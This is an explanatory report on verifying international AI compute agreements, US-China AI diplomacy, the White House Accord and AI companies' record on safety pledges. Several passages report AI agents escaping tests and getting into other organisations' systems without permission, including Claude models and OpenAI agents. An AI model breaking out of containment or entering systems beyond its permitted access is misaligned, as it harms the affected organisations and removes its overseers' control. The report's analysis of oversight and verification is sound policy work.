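New chips are fairly easy to follow because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to follow. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. If each of those were as powerful as an H100, together they would have about twelve times the estimated capacity of Huawei's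 Horinger site.

Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply, which gives the chip's maximum distance from each server. The chip would sign its reply with a private key, so a state that extracted the key could use another computer to answer in the chip's place. This method is less intrusive than a visit, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a capable government.

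#### Limiting the links between chips

A large training run needs many chips to keep exchanging updates to the model. A chip answering users' questions needs fast connections only to the few dozen or few hundred chips running the same copy of the model. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links out of it. The slow links could carry text but not the updates for a large training run. Inspectors would not have to see any code. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered this one of the best options if governments needed verification soon.

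Newer training methods have made bandwidth limits a weaker safeguard against data centres training a model together. In DiLoCo methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before exchanging a compressed summary of its changes. Before compression, an update to a model with 160 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 320 gigabytes and takes about seven hours to send over a 100-megabit internet connection. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that developers can compress updates 150-fold with little loss, which cuts the time to about three minutes (author's own calculation). Inspectors could set a tighter bandwidth limit, but the data centre might then be unable to serve images or video.

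#### Re-computing part of a training run

To prove how it trained a model, a developer can keep a full record of the run, including the data, settings, random seed and regular snapshots of the model. An inspector picks two consecutive snapshots, repeats the training between them and checks that the result matches the later one. Repeating a small random sample of these segments takes far less computation than repeating the whole run, and it can confirm almost any fact about how the developer made the model.

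Re-computation cannot detect work that the developer left out of the record. It also requires the developer to hand over its most valuable secrets, so it has to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

#### Building the checks into the hardware

A small secure processor could sit beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record what the chip does or limit which other chips it can communicate with. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could develop a version for existing chips in one to two years, and that producing and installing it would take perhaps another year.

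If this method worked, it would be the most informative one and would reduce the need for visits. But each government would have to believe that the other had not hidden a back door in the processor or the enclosure. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for any check that relies on the chips themselves.

#### Asking the people who know

Training a frontier model takes many people, and any of them might report a violation. An agreement could offer whistleblowers asylum and a secure way to report, and let inspectors interview staff on neutral ground. This needs no new technology and could expose cheating that no sensor was designed to detect.

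How reliably insiders would report cheating is unclear. Baker and colleagues note that this depends on how many accomplices a cheating state needs and how loyal they are. A state can choose loyal people and threaten their families, and it will need fewer of them as AI systems take over more of the research.

### A worked inspection

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips and says that it only serves existing models to users. An inspector could test the claim as follows:

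1. Count the chips, match them to the registry and install cameras.
2. Check the cabling, so that each group of 128 chips has only a slow link to the others.
3. Put a recording device on the cable that connects the data centre to the outside world, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. The device gives the inspector a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. The operator keeps the data itself.
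4. Later, pick some of the hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a sealed room with no outside connection. Computers there run the declared model on the recorded question and check that it gives the recorded answer. Only the result of the check leaves the room.
5. Add up the compute that the verified work would have needed, and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time.

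Steps 3 and 4 largely follow Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Random checks work well when lies are fairly common. If 1% of the records were false, 300 checks would find at least one false record about 95% of the time (author's own calculation).

But the audit only shows that the recorded traffic is genuine. A training run that used data already in the building and kept its results there would produce no outside traffic to audit. It would show up only in step 5, as chip time the operator couldn't explain.

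An operator could hide undeclared work within that sum. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ operations that actually took 1.5 × 10²⁵. The operator could declare an inefficient method, use an efficient one and put the spare computation toward something else.

Suppose 5% of the chip time remained unexplained, equivalent to 500 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about two months, and the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used for DeepSeek's R1 model in about eight. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take them 160 years (author's own calculation). This much unexplained time would therefore undermine an agreement that banned training above 10²⁴ operations, as one proposed treaty would, but would hardly matter to one that banned only the largest runs. Slow links between groups of chips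 would hinder a hidden run, but a single group of 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in under eight months.

Power meters could help an inspector tell training from inference, since the two usually draw electricity in different patterns. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could probably disguise training as inference by running it about 20% slower. An inspector would do better to record the power draw of approved code while watching it run, and then look for departures from that pattern. Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by practising on problems and getting scores for its answers, and much of the computing goes into producing those answers, which is inference.

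A failed check wouldn't prove cheating. Cankaya points out that a hash can fail to match because of a hardware fault or a bug in the inspector's software. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, but letting a cheat blame every anomaly on a fault would remove much of the checks' deterrent effect. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate them.

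### Finding chips that nobody declared

The state in this example could also train at an undeclared site instead of its declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the hardest part of verification, and found that existing proposals focus less on them than on monitoring known sites.

Satellites are good at finding large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, though the sample was small. They also warn that nobody can rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is actively hiding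 them.

Electricity records might reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s, with their cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. They also draw it day and night, whereas most businesses use much less when closed. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had such a steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic because millions of commercial customers use about as much power as a small data centre, but their objection is mostly about the amount of power, not how steady it is.

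Utilities have done something similar to detect power theft. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at as many as 4,000 sites, which Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power entering each part of the network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. But this comparison reveals only unmetered power, so a state-backed AI project could avoid detection by paying for its electricity.

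A state could also put the chips behind the meter of a factory that uses far more power than they do. Parshall accepts that grid data can't reveal these sites directly, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. If 100 such sites existed, visiting 3% of the possible hosts at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one (author's own calculation). In many of Parshall's scenarios, inspectors would make around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as US workplace safety inspectors make.

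These figures are for the United States searching its own territory. To use the method on China, American officials would need Chinese grid data they could trust and permission to enter Chinese factories. Parshall's analysis also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

#### Many small sites instead of one large one

Rahman modelled a developer that splits a training run among sites with no more than 16 H100s' worth of compute each. That is the limit for unregistered sites in a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. Reaching 10²⁴ operations would take two sites and $1.6 million of hardware, 10²⁵ would take 34 sites and $31 million, and 10²⁶ would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. At 10²⁶, the model would be only about as good as one from a normal run with a fifth of the compute,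 because it has to fit into each site's limited memory.

Rahman works at MIRI, and the results count against MIRI's own draft agreement, which would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. Rahman suggests limiting the memory of unregistered sites as well as their computing speed. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds two options. Governments could lower the size at which sites must register, though this would require more intrusive checks. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of traffic, though a competent cheat might disguise these.

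Splitting a training run across more sites makes each site harder to detect but gives inspectors more sites to find. If each site had an independent 5% chance of being discovered, inspectors would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one site if there were two, 83% if there were 34, and almost 100% if there were 4,706 (author's own calculation). Inspectors therefore have a decent chance of catching a secret attempt to train a frontier model. A ban on much smaller runs would depend on knowing where nearly every chip is.

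### How much time would a cheat need?

Discovery deters a cheat only if it comes early enough for the other side to respond. Parshall aims for discovery within two years, based on the longest training run that would be worthwhile. If chips and algorithms are improving quickly, a developer that starts later can overtake one that started earlier on worse technology. Parshall assumes that under a strict agreement algorithms would become 50% more efficient each year and hardware would improve by 6%, so runs longer than about two years would not make sense. To complete 10²⁷ operations in that time, a cheat would need about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts, which satellites should be able to spot if the chips were in one place.

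If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, the same formula gives less than nine months (author's own calculation). An agreement that limited chips but let research continue would leave inspectors much less time.

Research is also much harder to police than large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a state that develops better algorithms on a small secret cluster, then uses them to train a model on its large, monitored cluster. Inspectors could check the monitored run for unfamiliar methods, but they couldn't do this if the state also did the final training in secret.

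Nobody knows how far today's models are from AGI, so nobody knows how long a state that broke the agreement would need to gain a decisive lead. Inspectors would have several chances to catch it if it needed several more generations of models, but even a well-run inspection system might be too slow if one good idea and a modest amount of compute were enough.

### Inspection exposes secrets

An inspector who could read all the code running in a data centre could answer many of these questions with today's equipment. But the inspector might also take the code back to their own country, and the country that is ahead has more to lose from this. American officials who worry about China stealing model weights may refuse the kind of inspection they would want China to accept.

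Better technology could reduce the conflict. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is correct without revealing the data. The sealed room in the worked inspection serves the same purpose. Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that such a scheme is workable if governments install simple monitoring hardware in data centres and create a shared facility that both sides have verified.

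Neither government will trust the other's chips in that facility, so Cankaya proposes running the same check on several simple machines from different suppliers and comparing the results. Cankaya also wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The system is still only a design, and Cankaya published it partly so that specialists could find its faults.

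Governments could protect some secrets more easily if they planned for inspections when choosing where to build AI data centres. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping the centres away from military bases, so that inspectors can visit a centre without being let into a base. Careful siting is little help when the AI is inside weapons. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to any detailed rules for mobile military devices, which makes the promise by Trump and Xi especially hard to check.

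### The nuclear comparison

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material into weapons. It keeps accounts of declared material, inspects sites, watches them with cameras, studies satellite images and takes environmental samples. A registry of AI chips would resemble these accounts, and cameras in data centres would do much the same job as those in nuclear plants.

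Environmental sampling, which can detect traces of uranium enrichment long afterwards, has no good equivalent in AI. After a forbidden training run, the same chips can go back to being used to answer users' questions. Checking only what a state declares is also risky. In the 1980s Iraq worked on nuclear weapons at secret facilities while its declared ones were under IAEA safeguards.

Mauricio Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), concludes that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before, but only with substantial preparation. Governments would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. They would also need to start running an incomplete inspection system before they had the political will for a full one, so they could close the gaps quickly once they did.

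## What have governments agreed, and what have they left to companies?

No international agreement limits how capable a frontier model may be or how fast anyone may develop one, so the inspectors described above would have no limits to enforce. Since 2023, governments have mostly agreed on statements of concern and further talks. The United States and China have also said that people should stay in charge of certain military decisions. The US federal government has left most of the work of controlling frontier AI to the companies that build it.

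### The diplomatic record

| Date | Place | Who agreed | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, UK | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | AI could cause catastrophic harm, and governments should study the risks together |
| May 2024 | Seoul | 27 countries, not including China, and the EU | To work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
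| February 2025 | Paris | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | AI should be inclusive, sustainable and safe |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Voluntary cooperation, mostly on spreading AI's benefits |
| July 2026 | Geneva | UN member states | To exchange views on governing AI |
| September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | To hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for incidents |
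| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

No court or inspectorate can enforce any of these. A government that ignored one would risk embarrassment, and perhaps some retaliation.

At the Bletchley summit, the United States and China signed the same warning about frontier AI. The summit also led to an international scientific report on the risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ministers came closer to discussing limits in Seoul six months later, when they agreed to work together on defining the thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards. If governments had settled on those thresholds, they could later have written them into a treaty.

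The Paris summit did not take this up. Its statement focused much more on access to AI and AI's effects on jobs and the environment. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but that declaration set even weaker expectations for governments on safety.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Geneva meeting as a yearly forum, along with a panel of 40 scientific experts. It restricted both to non-military uses of AI, and the forum ends with a summary by its chairs instead of a set of rules. Despite these limits, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel in February 2026, the only countries to do so.

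In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, also opened a binding treaty on AI for signature. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it, but signatories are not bound until they ratify it. The treaty requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It leaves out national defence and sets no limits on how capable AI systems can be, and China is not part of it.

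The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it is fairly clear what would violate it. Both leaders probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither had any obvious wish to let a computer start a nuclear war. But neither can inspect the other's command systems to check that the other is complying. The statement also sets no limit on how far AI may shape the warnings and advice a leader would rely on when deciding.

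### Washington, September 2026

After a three-day summit between Trump and Xi in Washington in late September 2026, the US and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned talks in November on AI's risks and benefits. American and Chinese officials had held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but those ended without a joint statement.

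The two governments' statements agree on these main points. China's Foreign Ministry published a single page with few details, which mentioned a planned memorandum on preventing crises between the two militaries. The American version named the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and set November as the deadline for the next meeting, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House also said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

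Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and got into a Chinese hospital's computers, much as OpenAI's agents got into Australian government systems. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could clear that up. The channel wouldn't require either side to trust the other much or let in inspectors.

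But Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. In the hospital example, Washington might decide that the break-in was too minor or too embarrassing to report. It might also not know about the break-in, since the company would probably find out first. A channel between governments works much better if companies have to report incidents promptly to their own government.

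The Trump-Xi summit set no limits on AI development. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University attributed this to the value both governments see in AI for global competition. Kreps said they want to avoid a catastrophe, but competition "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, was more positive about the summit as a whole, and thought regular contact between officials and militaries could make relations stable without relying on the two leaders getting along.

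### Shenzhen, November 2026

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in different ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
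- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These three versions would rule out different things. If a general orders an attack and sends a hundred drones that choose their own targets, the first version would seem to forbid it, because the drones make military decisions with nobody involved. Under the middle version, the answer depends on whether a single drone strike counts as a major action. The last version allows the attack, because a human launched the operation. Being "involved" is also a weak requirement, since it covers an officer who approves every target on a screen without time to check it.

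All of these versions come from Bessent, who was listing the achievements of Trump's trip. A published text that both governments accepted would settle which version they meant. The understanding covers far more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but what would violate it is much less clear.

Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the understanding. In the same interview he argued that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The two governments were therefore cooperating on how armies use AI while competing as hard as before to build the best models.

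It is unclear whether the AI dialogue promised in September took place by its November deadline or produced anything. Bessent credited the military understanding to Trump and Xi themselves. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What companies had already promised

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law requires it to make or keep. American governments have relied on these commitments since July 2023, when the Biden White House obtained them from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM, Adobe and Palantir, made similar promises that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

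In July, the companies promised to have staff and outside experts attack new models before release to look for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights against theft, let outsiders report flaws, and tell each other and governments about risks. They would publish what each major new model could and could not do, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and research AI's risks to society and its possible benefits. The promises were meant to last until regulations covered mostly the same issues, and they applied only to models more powerful than the best available at the time.

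At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies went further, including the Chinese developer Zhipu and companies from South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a frontier safety policy explaining what safeguards it would apply if a model had certain dangerous capabilities. The policy would also set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model was intolerable. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

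The Seoul commitments therefore included a promise to stop, which no government had made to another. But each company would choose its own thresholds, measure its own models against them, and decide whether its safeguards were good enough, so it could keep its word by setting the thresholds high. Companies have a mixed record of keeping these promises.

Some companies also let the US government test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this in August 2024. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to provide early access to new models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would check the models for national security risks before their public release. This gives officials information that a published policy does not, but an agreement to share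 a model does not give them the power to block its release.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, three days after the two governments announced the results of their summit, Trump hosted American AI executives at the White House. There he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which "super intelligence" means AI in general.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, were not among them. The terms take up a single page and set out what companies training and deploying frontier models should do. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers:

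1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. The company also makes sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
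3. **An outside assessor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The words about hacking are a response to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve.

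If a model breaks out of a test again, none of the four layers obliges the company to tell the government, the public or the other signatories what happened. The company's monitoring should detect the breakout, and the internal team should find out why the barriers failed and have them repaired. The outside assessor should check whether the repair works, and the board committee should read the assessor's report and press the managers if it doesn't. This is a sensible way to run a company, and banks and airlines have similar arrangements.

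| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 7 American companies | 16 companies from several countries, including China | 6 American companies |
| Outside checks | Experts test models before release | Outside evaluators where appropriate | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| What the public learns | Each major model's abilities and limits | The company's safety policy | No reporting duty in the four layers |
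| When a company must stop | No rule | When it can't keep risk below its own threshold | No rule |

The Accord is stronger than the earlier promises on how a company should organise its safety work, especially in giving the board a definite job, but weaker on what the public can see and when development should stop. Five of its six signatories were among the companies that made the original promises at Seoul, and nothing in the four layers cancels those promises.

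#### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, as Basu reported. Courts and officials can enforce a constitution, but Mascellino notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump also told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company that breaks its word may lose the trust of customers, staff or the president, but the breach itself is not illegal.

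US consumer protection law is a partial exception. It forbids companies to deceive the public, so the Federal Trade Commission could in principle act against one that falsely claimed to follow the Accord. The commission would have to prove the claim false, which is difficult when the promise is as vague as having "robust" controls.

The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and promised to carry them out either way. There is no sign that Congress has since made any of them law. On 4 October, the administration created the "Super Intelligence Force". The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and its members include Vice President Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety policies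 and report serious incidents, so American companies do face some binding rules.

### Is it better than waiting for a treaty?

The administration presented the Accord as a deliberate choice rather than a stopgap. On the day of the signing, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu describes Sacks as treating the job as done.

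The Accord's main advantage over an international deal is speed. A company can set up a checking team in weeks, whereas a treaty with China could take years, and some of the technology needed to verify one doesn't exist yet. The Accord also works without China's cooperation. If a model is about to escape from an American data centre, the company's own engineers are best placed to stop it, and better controls there would help whatever China did.

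Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". It may not achieve much by itself. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out that it calls for independent assessors without defining who is qualified, what makes them independent, or what to do about conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality.

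For example, a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, which would then be assessing its own work. Or the company could ask for a test of its chatbot's defences against hackers and leave out the more powerful model it uses internally. A favourable report would be accurate about what the assessor examined, but customers might take it as approval of the whole company. Desai wants assessors to have minimum qualifications, disclose their business ties, explain their methods, and submit their work to outside review.

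Schellman sells this kind of assessment, so stricter rules would probably bring it business, but the objection doesn't depend on Desai's motives. Since 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, US law has limited the other services that accountants can sell to American companies they audit. The Accord has no comparable rules for AI assessors, and the company being assessed chooses and pays them.

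The board committee has a similar weakness. Directors can challenge a chief executive only if the chief executive can't easily replace them. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can easily replace directors.

Better auditors would not change the competition between companies. Suppose an excellent assessor tells one of the six companies that its next model is unsafe and will take four months to fix. The Accord does not require the other five to wait, and it does not apply to Chinese developers. The company must either release the model despite the warning or lose four months to its rivals. An international agreement, or a law that bound every American developer, could change that choice, so some critics want both. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

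### "We must not lose to China"

For several years, American politicians have used competition with China as an argument against binding rules. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Later that year, Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state AI laws, which supporters defended partly by arguing that a patchwork of rules would help China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

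In September 2026, he repeated his slogan about winning AI to reporters in Ireland and played down the need for a slower pace. Company leaders feel the same pressure, including those who want to slow down. When Amodei called for slower progress that month, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. Altman, announcing that OpenAI would scale back some of its development, said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which covers competition among American companies but not competition with China.

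The argument is strong against a rule that would greatly slow American developers but not Chinese ones. Someone who believes the loser of the race would be at the winner's mercy has good reason to oppose such a rule.

It has much less force against the kind of measures in the Accord. The six companies have said they will carry out all four layers whether or not the law requires it. If they mean it, a law with the same content would hardly slow them down. It would mostly affect a signatory that broke its promise or a developer that never made one. Supporters of self-regulation can answer that laws are slow to change and that regulators tend to add requirements. A law written in 2026 might force companies to keep running tests that were no longer useful by 2028. But that objection is about how to write a law, and it doesn't depend on competition from China.

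An agreement that slowed both countries by the same amount would let the United States keep whatever lead it had over China, so fear of losing that lead is not by itself a reason to reject one. Yet days after the Accord, Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). If the government won't bind American companies alone because of the rivalry, and won't pursue limits on both countries, it is left mostly with voluntary promises.

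The risk that Beijing might cheat is a better reason to avoid a deal with China, but it is also a reason to work on verification. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. It did not ask for a slowdown yet. An official who was sure that China would break any agreement could still support much of this work, because it would include better ways to detect cheating.

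## Have AI companies kept their safety promises?

AI companies have kept many of their promises to test models and publish the results. They have a worse record on promises to stop when a model is too dangerous. At least one company has released a model that failed the company's own safety test, but companies have more often rewritten a promise before it could become much of a burden.

### The White House promises of 2023

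Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the Biden administration's commitments by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests that closely follow the original wording. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three tests: whether the company has cybersecurity measures for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits which staff can access the weights. A company passed a test only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

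The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each got 67% and Nvidia got 50%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% fits its results for individual companies.) They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let officials test their models.

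A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, and a company might have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each published enough to pass two of the three tests on weights, so the other companies could probably have said more.

The scoring was also generous in places. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, which was worth 13 percentage points. Meta passed the test on protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. All 30 tests counted equally, so a company could score 90% without showing that it protects its model weights at all (author's calculation).

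The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. Every company passed the test on reporting what its models can do, but companies advertise that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to publish a report, perhaps after six months, on what they have done to fulfil each one.

### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and includes Chinese and European companies. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies. These are the overall grades and two of the six areas:

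| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI. No company got above D+ for it.

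The grades measure how good a company's precautions are, not whether it keeps its promises. A company that promised very little and did all of it would still fail. The reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed. The reviewers also generally had to assume that companies' official reports were true.

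The Future of Life Institute itself advocates AI regulation and launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for it in early 2026. Its president, Max Tegmark, said in 2025 that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and called for binding standards, according to the institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. A panel less worried about the risks might well have given higher grades.

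Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release open-weight models. Its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models, so they can add whatever safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models. This is a reasonable objection to grading Mistral on how it monitors users, because it can't see most of them, but a poor reason for not publishing a safety framework or testing models carefully before release. Those steps arguably matter more for open-weight models, since Mistral can't recall them if something goes wrong.

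#### Four companies and their promises to pause

The Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Six months earlier, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had found conditions for halting development in 8 of the 12 published company policies, including those of all four companies. METR, a research group that helped develop the idea of such policies, quotes Meta's promise to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold if the company could not reduce the risk.

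The evidence against Anthropic and OpenAI is stronger than the evidence against Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI confirm in their own documents that some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the evidence in the Index is mostly a reviewer's judgement that they have retreated. The two companies may have changed their policies after METR's count, or METR and the reviewers may have read the same words differently.

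### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out "AI Safety Levels", which matched dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger defences against misuse and theft, and would have to wait if they weren't ready.

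According to PC Gamer, Anthropic originally said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. In October 2024 the company reaffirmed a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", as the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records.

That document is version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment. It lists the safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt, but says of them that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Whether Anthropic promises to delay now depends partly on its competitors:

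| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival is close | Delay as needed until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, clearly has strong safeguards | Delay as needed until its own are at least as good |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
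| Rivals are close, and some have weak or unknown safeguards | No commitment to delay |

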